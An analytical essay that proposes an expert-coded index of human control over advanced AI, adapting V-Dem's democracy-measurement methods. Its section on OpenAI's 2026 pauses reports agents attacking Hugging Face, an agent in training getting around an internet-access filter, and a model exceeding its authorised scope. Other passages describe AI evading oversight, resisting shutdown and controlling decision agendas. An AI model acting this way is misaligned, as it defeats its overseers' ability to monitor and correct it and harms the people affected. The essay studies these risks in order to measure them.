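# Designing an expert-coded index of human control over advanced AI

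## Why a slow loss of control is hard to measure, and how democracy is scored

An expert-coded index is a set of scores based on specialists' judgment. Several experts independently answer a fixed set of questions about the same case, and a statistical procedure combines their answers into one number with a margin of uncertainty. Political scientists use such indices to track qualities that cannot be measured directly, such as the independence of courts or the fairness of elections. The same approach might suit a newer worry, that people could gradually lose control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Human control here means people's ability to set the goals that AI systems serve and to correct, stop or replace those systems. No expert-coded index of human control over AI is known to be in operation, so a design for one has to borrow most of its methods, especially from the measurement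 of democracy.

### Gradual disempowerment

Disempowerment is a lasting fall in people's ability to influence outcomes that matter to them. Most writing on the extreme risks of AI has dealt with deliberate misuse or a sudden seizure of power by AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route to a similar end. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people tolerably well today because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought, which limits how far they can drift from what people want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues think this dependence matters more than it seems to, because nobody has seen a society without it.

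In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payment for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI systems take over the work, households lose their wages, and with them the spending through which they influence what producers make. Governments also need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits with today's oil-rich states, which can ignore their citizens because they do not depend on them for revenue. Automated security forces also might not refuse orders, as soldiers and police can. The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have so far needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its adherents' communities tended to die out with them. That limit weakens once AI systems can write, spread and select ideas among themselves.

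This can happen without machines plotting against people, because competition discourages human oversight. A firm that keeps close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and governments face the same pressure from rival governments. It is also hard to use one social system, such as the state, to correct another, such as the economy. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, household budgets recover, but citizens then rely for income on a government that no longer depends on them.

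In the mild form of the end state, relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than ever, but have less say over the economy and government. In the severe form, absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy on paper. The mild form is harder to measure because growth, crime and public services might all improve while it happens.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of this type include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have often resisted or redirected new technologies, and conflict over AI could change or reverse this course. The objection seems right as a point about forecasting, although Kulveit and colleagues do think that people can still intervene. It is less of a reason to give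 up on measurement, because a score that can rise as well as fall would help to show whether events fit the thesis or Jedlička's objection.

### Why a count of accidents would miss it

Counting accidents requires an agreed definition of failure and a date for each failure. A gradual loss of control may have neither. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the think tank RAND, said in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that there might be no clear moment at which people lose their agency. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the lack of a single culprit and a single defining event as a key characteristic of this risk. The paper allows for a critical event at the end, when a society weakened by many smaller disruptions collapses, but a measure that detects only the collapse comes too late to be useful.

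An accident count could even improve as human control declines. Kulveit and colleagues note that control can erode while every individual AI system does exactly what its operators asked, in which case a register of malfunctions would stay empty. People also hand over decisions partly because the systems look reliable, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes, so they might hand over authority faster as accidents become rarer.

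Counting the decisions that people still make is not much safer. *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Homeland Security Newswire's version of the interview, lists three ways in which Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon say AI could erode agency. Automation can cut people out of a decision, or AI systems can join the group that decides. The most subtle way is agenda control, where a person still makes the choice but AI has already shaped the list of options. Agenda control would not change the count, because a person still signs off on every decision.

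Researchers have proposed better measures. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how wide a range of tasks one system handles. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends tracking the human share of "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement settles a question. Kulveit and colleagues list the AI share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the proportion of widely consumed content that people create, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still follow it.

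All of these are worth collecting, but someone has to interpret them. Suppose the staff of a hospital override an AI system's advice half as often as they did two years ago. The advice may have improved, or the staff may have stopped checking it, and the override rate alone can't distinguish the two. Kulveit and colleagues leave open the research question of how to tell AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. They add that for many of the systems in question researchers "lack external reference points". The answer also depends on values as well as facts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that any verdict on disempowerment involves a judgment about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

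Empirical work has begun with individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed real conversations with AI assistants on a large scale and found some users who treated the assistant as an authority and some who appeared to follow its scripts for personal decisions word for word. In user feedback data, interactions with the potential for disempowerment became more common over time, for reasons the study could not settle. The study focused on individuals because they were practical to study, so its results do not show whether an economy or a government has become less responsive to people. For military AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that the field still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and that subtle losses of control may go undetected until people have already ceded authority.

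### Democracy as the nearest precedent

Scholars of democracy have long faced a version of this problem. A coup has a date, but *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Baron, Blair and colleagues, 2024) describes democratic erosion as piecemeal changes that add up slowly, often made by an elected leader, such as weakening a court, harassing a newspaper or relaxing term limits. Each step may look minor or even lawful.

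Baron and colleagues compare three ways of measuring such erosion, each of which has a counterpart for AI. One is to count events. Their consortium's dataset records 5,979 events from 143 countries between 2000 and 2023. It shows clearly how erosion unfolds in a given country, but the counts do not make a usable score, because a successful coup and a crackdown on a single protest each add one to the total. A tally of AI incidents would have the same problem.

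Another way is to rely on facts that anyone can check, such as election results or the number of journalists in jail. These leave less room for bias and more room for omission. In Turkey an index of this type, which the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng built, stayed at about the same level from 2000 to 2020. Expert ratings fell steeply after 2012, in years when the government violently repressed mass protests and, after a failed coup in 2016, arrested opponents on a wide scale. Baron and colleagues conclude that the checkable facts probably understated the decline there. (Whether expert ratings overstate decline elsewhere is a matter of dispute.)

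That leaves expert judgment. V-Dem, a project that measures democracy, illustrates the need for it with a legislature. Anyone can look up whether the legislature has the legal right to investigate the government, but judging how far it does so in practice takes someone who knows the country and the subject. Political scientists call the legal position de jure and the practice de facto, and the distinction applies to AI with little change. A company's rules may give an employee the power to shut a system down, but an outsider can't tell from those rules whether the employee would dare to use it.

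### How V-Dem produces a score

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), whose institute is at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, is among the most prominent sources of democracy data. According to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), scholars began drafting V-Dem's questions in 2009 and spent two years revising them. In a 2011 pilot, over 120 experts rated 12 countries, an easy and a hard one from each of six regions, and their roughly 450,000 ratings led to further changes. Full collection ran from March 2012 to autumn 2013, with some 2,000 experts and 167 countries. The 2018 release added historical data going back to 1789 for 91 countries. V-Dem now publishes an update every year. The March 2026 update covers 182 countries, and more than 5,000 experts have contributed to date.

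Coppedge and colleagues concede that there is no consensus on what democracy means beyond a vague notion of rule by the people. They drew seven principles from the literature and built full indices for five. They could not do so for majority rule and consensus, so they publish only measures of some core aspects of those two.

Each index has several layers, with indicators at the bottom. An indicator is one question, answered for one case and period on a fixed scale. V-Dem has 531 of them. A component is a group of indicators that measure one part of the concept, and it can have layers of its own. V-Dem's liberal component, for example, combines equality before the law, judicial constraints on the executive and legislative constraints on the executive. Formulas then combine components into the headline indices. Research assistants fill in the factual indicators from existing sources. Experts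 called coders answer the questions that require judgment, each rating cases independently. V-Dem aims for five coders on every such question for every country and year.

One question, for example, asks whether a national election was free of violence by anyone other than the government, the ruling party and their agents. Coders choose one of five answers, from 0 to 4. A 0 means widespread violence that left many people dead or displaced, a 2 means limited outbursts over a day or two in a small part of the country, and a 4 means a peaceful election.

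V-Dem's managers recruit coders for a country's elections survey, usually seven or more because some never finish. Each coder logs in to a website and rates every election in the period without consulting the others. For each rating, the coder also enters a number from 1 to 100 to show how confident they are in it.

The project now has about five answers for each election, each a whole number. A simple average of them could mislead because the scale is ordinal, meaning that its categories are ranked but the distances between them are unknown. The step from 3 to 4 may be much smaller than the step from 0 to 1. Coders also draw the lines between categories in different places, so two coders with the same events in mind may answer "somewhat" and "not really".

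V-Dem is trying to measure a latent trait, a quality that researchers cannot observe directly and must estimate from ratings or other signs. Here the trait is the level of election violence, which the team treats as a continuous scale from none to endemic. A statistical model places each election on the scale, corrects for coders who are habitually strict or lenient, and gives less weight to unreliable coders.

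The model produces a best estimate and an interval around it that covers 68% of the probability. The interval widens when coders disagree or when few of them have rated the case. Estimates mostly fall between −5 and 5, with 0 near the average for all countries and years. Since a score of 1.3 on this scale means little to most readers, V-Dem also translates its estimates back to the original categories. If the model gives an election a 90% chance of belonging in category 4 and a 10% chance of category 3, the translated score is 3.9.

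Before each release, the team compares the new estimates with the old ones and checks for odd coding, such as one coder giving the same answer every year while the others record change. It rarely intervenes, and in ten years it has removed the ratings of fewer than a dozen coders. The team then publishes the estimates, the intervals and the individual ratings, without the coders' names, so that outsiders can redo the analysis.

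### Where the analogy is weak

V-Dem's methods rely on more data than is yet available for AI. Its records span more than two centuries and, across successive releases, about 200 countries. Advanced AI has existed for only a few years, and few developers work at the frontier. Jedlička attributes leading AI research to seven large American technology companies and a handful of others, with a parallel effort in China.

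A statistical model can separate strict coders from lenient ones only if each has rated many cases. A V-Dem coder who covers one country from 1900 to 2025 provides 126 yearly ratings on a question, even if many repeat the year before. A coder who rated one AI developer every year since ChatGPT launched in 2022 would have provided five. Several hundred V-Dem coders have rated more than one country, but Coppedge and colleagues report that even this was not enough to make scores fully comparable between countries.

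Coders would also lack experience of the extremes. An expert on democracy can picture the lowest category by thinking of Italy under Mussolini. The bottom of a scale for human control over AI is hypothetical because, as Kulveit and colleagues themselves argue, every society so far has depended on people. Coders would have to imagine the worst case, and they may not all imagine the same one.

Evidence about human control over AI is also harder to find than evidence about democracy. Coppedge and colleagues write that a secretive regime cannot hide the existence of an election, and that nearly everyone who lives in or studies a country takes an interest in the result. An AI company's decision to let a system approve its own changes, however, may leave no public trace. The V-Dem team does not measure democracy inside corporations or at the global level, and acknowledges that other subjects may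 need other measurement strategies.

Since 2015, V-Dem's surveys have included short descriptions of invented cases. Coders can rate these without knowing any particular country, so the ratings show how each coder uses the scale. This method transfers to an index of human control more easily than some of V-Dem's other tools, but the index would probably have to rely on invented cases far more than V-Dem does because there are so few real ones.

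## Narrow and broad definitions of human control

Coders can't rate human control until the designers of the index define it. Scholars of democracy have faced the same kind of choice for decades, and they disagree mainly about how much the definition should include.

### Minimalists and maximalists

In *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski (2024) defends a minimalist definition of democracy, under which a regime is democratic if and only if people are free to choose and remove their governments. The definition does not depend on what a government does with its power. He calls a recent French immigration law racist and repulsive, but questions whether it is antidemocratic, since a freely elected parliament passed it and most of the public supports it.

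Maximalists want democracy to deliver something more, such as equality, justice or accountability. Przeworski objects that the more values people attach to democracy, the less often they will find it. People who disagree about values will also disagree about which countries are democracies, and nobody will have the standing to settle the question.

V-Dem lets users choose between a narrow and a broad definition of democracy. Coppedge and colleagues found seven principles of democracy in the literature: electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative, egalitarian, majoritarian and consensual. They treat the electoral principle as fundamental and would not call a regime without elections democratic in any sense. Their electoral index therefore feeds into each of the other four democracy indices. They also publish it separately, so a reader who sides with Przeworski can use it alone.

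Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen reviewed the leading democracy indices in 2002 and warned against definitions that are too narrow or too broad. If a definition has too few attributes, nearly every case satisfies it and the index doesn't separate good cases from bad ones. If it has too many, perhaps no real case satisfies it. An overly broad definition also builds in answers to questions that researchers ought to investigate. If economic equality is part of the definition of democracy, for instance, researchers can't use the index to find out whether democracy reduces inequality. Munck and Verkuilen concluded that no index of the time dealt satisfactorily with definition, measurement and aggregation together.

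### The counterparts for AI

A narrow definition of human control would follow Przeworski's definition of democracy. People have control over an AI system if they can stop or replace it, and it stays stopped until they decide otherwise. People who want very different things from AI could agree on this definition, and it leaves them free to delegate work to AI. Przeworski writes that defeats in a democracy are always temporary because there will be another election. A decision to hand work over to AI would be temporary in the same sense, as long as people could take the work back.

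A broad definition also requires that people set the goals the system serves, that people can challenge decisions that affect them, that someone understands the system well enough to know when to step in, and that people could manage without it. The working definition given earlier falls between the narrow and broad definitions, since it includes setting goals but not understanding the systems or being able to manage without them.

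The narrow definition covers more than it appears to. Przeworski concedes this about his own narrow definition of democracy, because voters can't freely remove a government without civil and political rights, neutral electoral machinery and a stable legal order. Stopping an AI system has prerequisites too. Suppose a hospital has let an AI system schedule every operation for five years, and nobody on the staff remembers how to do it by hand. The off switch works, but the managers would be reckless to use it. Being able to stop the system therefore requires freedom from dependence on it.

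The hospital may have got into this position willingly. Przeworski describes a similar trade-off in politics, where voters keep a competent government that breaks the rules and in doing so give up their ability to remove it later. By the narrow definition, the hospital has lost control even if everyone there agreed to each step and patients are better off.

This suggests that the core of an index should include any condition that people need in order to stop or replace the system. It should exclude the hoped-for benefits of control, such as safety, fairness or prosperity, so that researchers can later test whether control produces them. Under this rule, the core would include some understanding of the system and some independence from it. Goal-setting and the right to challenge decisions would get separate scores, because a person may be able to switch a system off without having any say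 in what it does while it is on. The rule will not settle every case. For example, understanding comes in degrees, and experts will disagree about how much of it a safe shutdown requires.

Even a clear definition can be hard to apply. Przeworski points out that researchers have classified Russia and Venezuela in different ways over the past thirty years. He also discusses measures that look democratic but are meant to serve the incumbent. Silvio Berlusconi in 2006 and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in 2014 both made it possible or easier for citizens abroad to vote. The ostensible purpose was to extend political rights, but both leaders were obviously trying to gain votes, though Berlusconi's attempt backfired. An AI company might similarly require three managers to approve any shutdown. That could prevent a hasty or malicious shutdown, or it could delay an urgent one, and a coder would have to judge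 which was more likely.

It is also hard to judge whether people can control an AI system if they have never tried. A party that has won every election might leave office if it lost, but voters can't be sure until it does lose. Similarly, if nobody has ever tried to stop an AI system, experts can't be sure that anyone could. A rehearsed shutdown is therefore better evidence of control than a written procedure.

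### Control as setting and achieving goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) complains that writers who warn about losing control rarely explain what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Outcomes that would happen whatever anyone did don't count, so humanity does not control the sunrise. Lucky results don't count either, so a lottery winner was not in control of winning.

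Chin and colleagues' framework has four requirements for control, which apply to a person, a company or a whole society. The first is that whoever is in control can keep setting goals, and can revise or abandon them when circumstances change. Chin and colleagues worry about organisations that let AI systems draft their strategy. Such systems tend to favour targets that are easy to measure, like revenue growth, and an organisation's stated aims can drift away from its values without any single decision being clearly wrong.

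The second requirement is a working control loop, in which someone observes what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes and then checks the result. A thermostat uses such a loop to control room temperature.

The third, requisite variety, is the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby's term for having enough capacity to deal with whatever the environment may bring. A heating system that copes with mild winters but not with blizzards lacks it. Chin and colleagues give the example of Klarna, a payments company that let an AI assistant take over much of its customer service. The assistant handled a reported 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for staff. But service on unusual cases then got worse, and Klarna's chief executive admitted that the cuts had gone too far and promised to rehire. By the narrow definition,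 Klarna kept fairly good control, because it could still reverse course.

The last requirement is goal alignment, meaning that the parts of an organisation pursue goals that serve the whole. Starbucks Korea had people involved at every stage of an advertising campaign and still published something that no one there would have wanted. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, it advertised a "tank" tumbler with a slogan that the public took as mocking the country's democracy movement. According to the company's investigation, an AI tool had produced the slogan when asked for a rhyme. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed off without opening the attachments. The slogan was reportedly added later and never submitted for approval.

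Chin and colleagues discuss a 2025 work by Watson and Brezovec, who regard control of social systems as a fantasy because outsiders can only nudge a system that follows its own logic. Chin and colleagues reply that observing a system and shaping its conditions is a form of control if it reliably brings about the desired results. This reply seems sufficient for an index. A government that steers companies through taxes and liability rules has some control over AI, even if no official operates an AI system directly.

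### Control over AI and control over outcomes

Most definitions of losing control to AI concern whether people can constrain what an AI system does. Chin and colleagues are more interested in whether people can still get what they need, such as a reliable food supply. People can lose one of these abilities without losing the other. For example, if evidence fabricated with AI overwhelms a court, the court can no longer decide cases properly, even though no AI system has escaped human command or gained any power. They conclude that people can lose control to AI far below the level of superintelligence, and that some already have.

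The divergence can also go the other way, as in relative disempowerment, where outcomes look excellent while people lose influence over them. In principle, this would fail the framework's first requirement, under which people must be able to change their goals as well as achieve them. In practice, the problem might go unnoticed until people wanted something that the AI systems did not provide.

An index should probably measure control over AI separately from control over outcomes, and make control over AI its core, because outcomes depend on too many other things. Chin and colleagues count missed trains, lost elections and epidemics as losses of control, and an index that fell during every epidemic would be a poor measure of control over AI. Under their definition, what is plausibly attainable also depends on the context and on the judgment of those who set the goal. A population that had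 given up on influencing its government might therefore seem to be in control because it could attain the few goals it had left. Chin and colleagues treat giving up as one way to lose control, but a coder would have to guess what people would have wanted if they had not given up.

With a narrow definition, the index could miss much of what *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, since people's wider influence can shrink even while every AI system obeys its operators. A companion score for outcomes would capture that loss while keeping the core index narrow.

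The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to produce, draws a related distinction between active and passive loss of control. It describes loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Its discussion of loss of control focuses on the active kind, in which AI systems undermine human control through their own behaviour, for instance by evading oversight or resisting shutdown. It sets aside passive loss, in which society relies so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that human control weakens.

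For active loss, Bengio and colleagues look for systems that are capable enough to undermine control, have a propensity to do so, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. Developers can test for many of the relevant capabilities in a laboratory, but they can't test for passive loss this way because it depends on what happens to the people and institutions around the system. A hospital that can't schedule operations without AI has suffered a passive loss even if the AI always follows instructions.

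An index needs to cover both kinds of loss, since each leaves people unable to stop something they might want to stop. But coders should record which kind they see, because better security around a model might prevent an active loss and do nothing for the hospital.

### Whose control counts

Suppose a dictator has AI systems that carry out every order, never resist correction and shut down on command. This is complete human control under the narrow definition, because a human can stop the systems at any time, even though most people in that country would have no control over them.

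The comparison with democracy fails here because Przeworski's definition specifies who must be able to remove the government, the citizens as a body, while "People can stop the system" does not specify which people. Chin and colleagues therefore insist that any claim about control has to specify who is in control and at what level. For example, a company can direct its delivery drivers without deciding how they steer, and one group can control a situation over which another has lost control.

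The designers of an index could make equality part of the definition, so that the dictator scores badly. A low score could then mean either that humans had lost control of AI systems or that a few people had firm control of them. These problems have different remedies, and readers could not tell from the score which one it reflected. V-Dem handles equality through a separate egalitarian principle, which concerns whether all groups have the same political capabilities in law and in practice. An AI index could also measure equality separately.

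The AI Power Disparity Index, a proposal for this separate measure, would track how power over AI is distributed among four groups: the technology sector, governments, academia and civil society. It treats power as a relation between two actors. For each pair, it would describe the resources one actor can draw on, how it uses them, which of the other's actions it can affect and how strongly, and the burden the attempt places on each side. A technology company, for example, has data and money, and can use them to influence academic research by funding it. So far the proposal is a conceptual framework with no scores.

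The proposed index compares human groups with one another, so it would measure something different from an index of human control. The dictator's country would have high human control and extreme disparity. If AI displaced the influence of all four groups at the same rate, human control could collapse while disparity stayed the same. Someone who saw only one of the two measures could badly misjudge either situation.

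The proposal for the Power Disparity Index recommends completing it with a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views before each new round. In the first round, experts would consider whether the general idea is sound. In later rounds, they would consider which actors and dimensions to include, what data to use, how to handle gaps and who should publish the results. The rounds would continue until the answers stopped changing. Anonymity matters because some participants have power over others, and a campaigner might hesitate to contradict a large technology company in an open meeting. Recruitment would start with the designers' personal networks, then deliberately target groups those networks had missed.

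A Delphi process would suit choosing a definition of human control, where the aim is to find out what people with different interests can accept. It would suit the annual ratings less well. V-Dem's margins of uncertainty depend partly on disagreement between coders who work independently. In a Delphi process, participants see the group's answers and may revise their own, which would hide part of that disagreement.

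### Whether more control is better

Readers of an index may treat a higher score as an improvement. In 2022, the philosopher Sven Nyholm disputed that more control over AI is always better. As Chin and colleagues summarise his argument, control has several dimensions, such as how direct and how robust it is, and its value depends on what someone controls. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people is not, with slavery as the extreme case. Some forms of control over AI might therefore be bad as well. Vacek replied in 2023 that people should want control over AI that is limited but still considerable.

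Vacek's position is easier to build an index around, though it leaves open where the limit lies. The strength of Nyholm's objection depends partly on whether people could wrong current or future AI systems by controlling them. An index of human control can't settle that question, but its designers can avoid prejudging it by describing the score as a measurement and not claiming that the maximum is ideal.

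Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which tighter control in one place tends to reduce it elsewhere. A manager who dictates every step to a team of researchers may lose control over whether they solve the problem. Likewise, people who approve every small action of an AI system may have no attention left for the important ones. The index should therefore measure what people can do, and not give higher scores for frequent intervention.

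### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its own work several times in 2026, and these decisions are a useful test of both definitions. The first pause followed an attack on 11–13 July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) traced the attack to a large group of OpenAI's own AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026), it also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, until 28 August.

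Another incident followed within a month. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that on 20 September an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026) instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. On 28 September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

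This looks like control by the narrow definition, because people at OpenAI decided to stop the work and it stopped. The restart in August does not change that, because control includes the freedom to resume, provided people make the decision. But this was a fairly easy test, since a company can halt a training run or delay a launch without taking away anything customers depend on. Withdrawing a product that thousands of businesses had built into their daily work would be a much better test of whether people can still stop these systems.

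The July incident also exposes a gap in the narrow definition. OpenAI established on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. OpenAI may have had the power to stop the agents throughout, but for that week it did not know it needed to. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the sensing part of the control loop had failed. This is a strong argument for including some knowledge of what a system is doing in the core definition.

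OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that would not stay within its limits, from the public. The case is evidence of weak control over the model but also of control over its release. A single question about "control at OpenAI" would force coders to average the two, so they need one question about the system's behaviour and another about what people did in response.

The broad definition gives a less favourable result, mainly because OpenAI itself chose to pause and will judge when to resume. According to the Associated Press, it will restart training once it is confident that it has additional safeguards in place. A pause of this kind shows that a company's leaders can restrain their own systems when they want to, but it gives little evidence about whether anyone else could restrain those systems if the leaders did not.

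That had not changed much by 7 October 2026. OpenAI and five other companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors on 29 September, but *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (NDTV Profit, September 2026) described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. OpenAI's pause also did not bind its competitors, and Google unveiled its next system on 30 September (*Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 9to5Google, September 2026). A coder could reasonably have raised OpenAI's score that week and left the industry's score unchanged.

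## Choosing what to score: systems, companies, sectors, countries or the world

Coders also need to know the unit of analysis, meaning the thing they are rating. It could be a single AI system, a company, one country's hospitals or the whole world, and the choice affects nearly everything else in the design.

V-Dem scores countries, but it does not define them by international law alone. Coppedge and colleagues look for the territories with the most autonomy, or those that serve as "operational units of governance". These places are governed in their own way, so the answers to V-Dem's questions would probably differ from those for neighbouring places. *Country Coding Units* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) lists nine criteria, including defined borders, a capital and self-rule in domestic affairs. V-Dem scores Taiwan and Hong Kong separately from China because politics works differently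 there, and it takes no position on who has the rightful claim. It also scores the territories of the British Empire separately, since a single score would have hidden enormous variation. The Soviet Union gets one score because its government was fairly centralised.

An index of human control can't leave out corporations, transnational movements and the global level as easily as V-Dem does, because companies build the most advanced AI systems and sell them across borders. It can still follow V-Dem's reasoning and draw each unit's boundaries where the way of governing changes.

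### Five candidates

Good units to score differ from one another in their level of human control, are open enough for coders to see what happens inside them, last long enough to show a trend, and are numerous enough to fit a statistical model.

| Unit | Does control vary? | Can coders see it? | Does it last? | Are there enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model or deployed system | Yes, even for one model in different settings | Partly | Often only months | Many, but short-lived |
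| Developer | Yes | Mainly from inside the company | Years, barring mergers | A dozen or so at the frontier |
| Sector within a country | Yes | Yes, for people who work in it | Decades | Hundreds |
| Country | Yes, but one score hides differences between sectors | Only in part, since no expert knows every sector | Decades | Nearly 200 |
| World | Only over time | In broad outline | Yes | One |

Individual models would be hard to score in an annual survey, though engineers might prefer them because developers already test models one at a time. Developers often replace a model version within months, so the survey would rarely rate the same version twice. People may also supervise a model closely in a hospital and hardly at all in a call centre, so its score would depend on which setting a coder had in mind.

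Short-lived units do not by themselves prevent a continuous series. V-Dem has one for Eritrea from 1900, although it has been an Italian colony, a British-run territory, a part of Ethiopia and an independent state. Coppedge and colleagues admit that deciding which entity continues which is somewhat arbitrary, so they publish each unit's history and let users divide it differently. An AI index could join successive versions of a model in the same way, but that would not solve the problem of the hospital and the call centre.

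The index should score developers separately, because their staff can change or withdraw a model on which thousands of organisations rely. But there are too few developers to base the whole index on them, and a developer's score is little help in judging whether a hospital could manage without its product.

Countries persist over time, and they have laws and regulators that coders can study. But hardly anyone knows how a country's courts, hospitals and army all use AI. V-Dem has a similar problem with democracy, and recruits experts who know both a country and a particular subject, such as elections or courts. Countries also share suppliers, so if 60 countries use models from the same three companies, trouble at one company could lower 20 scores in the same year. An analyst who treated those as 20 separate pieces of evidence would be badly overconfident.

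*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* takes the whole world as its unit. It represents people's influence at a given time as a number from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence), and treats the probability that they permanently lose it separately. The two can differ, for example if people have a lot of influence today but are likely to lose it for good. Coders should rate only present influence, or an optimist and a pessimist will give different scores to the same facts. The world is a poor unit for coders to rate directly, because they would have to average every country and every use of AI in their heads. It is better to calculate a world score from the scores of smaller units.

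A sector within a country does best on the four tests but is still rather broad. One hospital may use AI to read scans, schedule operations and decide how many nurses to employ, with a different degree of human control over each. Designers need a unit to score that is smaller than a sector but lasts longer than an AI model.

### Who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux offer a way to define it using a model from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if it can settle a question whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any single member would end this power. Moon and Boudreaux propose to measure the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

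In a hypothetical panel, three officials, Ana, Ben and Carla, decide by majority vote. Any two of them can settle a question, so there are three minimal coalitions of two people each. AI could weaken the officials' control in three ways, which Moon and Boudreaux call human disenfranchisement, AI enfranchisement and AI agenda control.

In a case of human disenfranchisement, the agency automates Carla's part of the work, abolishes her seat and requires Ana and Ben to agree. The one remaining minimal coalition still has two members, both human, so a coder who checked only its size and membership would miss that Carla no longer has any say.

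Under AI enfranchisement, a system takes over Carla's seat instead. There are still three minimal coalitions of two, but two of them now include the system. Ana and Ben can outvote it as long as they agree. If a second system then replaces Ben, and both systems run on the same model and always vote alike, Ana can never change the result, even though she appears to have as much power as either system. Coders therefore need to know whether coalition members decide independently, as well as how many there are.

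When an AI controls the agenda, all three officials keep their seats. Suppose they must choose which backlog of claims to clear first. Ana's order of preference is disability, family, pensions. Ben's is family, pensions, disability, and Carla's is pensions, disability, family. A majority prefers disability to family (Ana and Carla), family to pensions (Ana and Ben), and pensions to disability (Ben and Carla).

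If an AI system schedules the votes, it can determine the result by choosing their order, even though officials cast every vote. If it puts family against pensions first, family wins and then loses to disability in the second vote. If it starts with pensions against disability, pensions win and then lose to family.

The officials might anticipate this and vote tactically, but that may not protect them. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) model an agenda setter who has no vote and makes proposals over several rounds, while all preferences are common knowledge. They find that the setter can have "dictatorial power" when the voters' preferences are manipulable, which roughly means that for any outcome except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. The officials' preferences meet this condition if the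 AI system ranks the backlogs as Ana does. If a majority had preferred pensions to each of the other options, the system could not have displaced pensions once they were on the agenda, though it might have kept them off it altogether.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *AI Decision Support Systems* that software can affect military commanders' judgment even when it only advises them. The software structures the decision before a person considers it, and its recommendations are hard to verify under time pressure. The officer still gives the order, so coders need a separate question about who draws up the options.

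Moon and Boudreaux's model has an end state in which one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux described this to RAND as a situation where AI systems are in control and would have to decide to give power back. A human dictator would also meet the mathematical condition, so the membership of the coalition matters as much as the number of coalitions. Nobody could identify this end state by studying a single decision. An AI system that can settle welfare claims may be no great concern, but the same system might also be able to settle questions about policing and electricity. An index would detect that only if it compared many decisions.

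RAND is turning the model into "agency audits", which would assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making. The model defines the quantities to measure, but only a trial with coders could show whether outside experts would agree on who belongs to a real coalition.

### The decision domain

Based on the model, the index could score decision domains. A decision domain is a recurring question that people or AI systems settle under the same rules, in one place and over one period, such as who receives disability benefit in a given country in 2026. Two decisions belong to the same domain if the same participants can settle both and the options come from the same source. Otherwise they get separate scores, for the same reason that V-Dem scores an empire's colonies separately.

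Membership of a coalition should depend on influence in practice. An official who has ten seconds to approve each recommendation is formally part of the decision, but probably can't change many outcomes. Where V-Dem measures both the law and the practice, it similarly builds its indices mainly on the practice.

A decision domain can outlast the software used in it. Governments awarded disability benefits long before they had AI systems to help, so a coder could rate that domain for every year since, say, 2010. This would provide more ratings from each coder, but nearly all the ratings for the early years would be at the top of the scale, so there would still be little evidence of how each coder uses the bottom.

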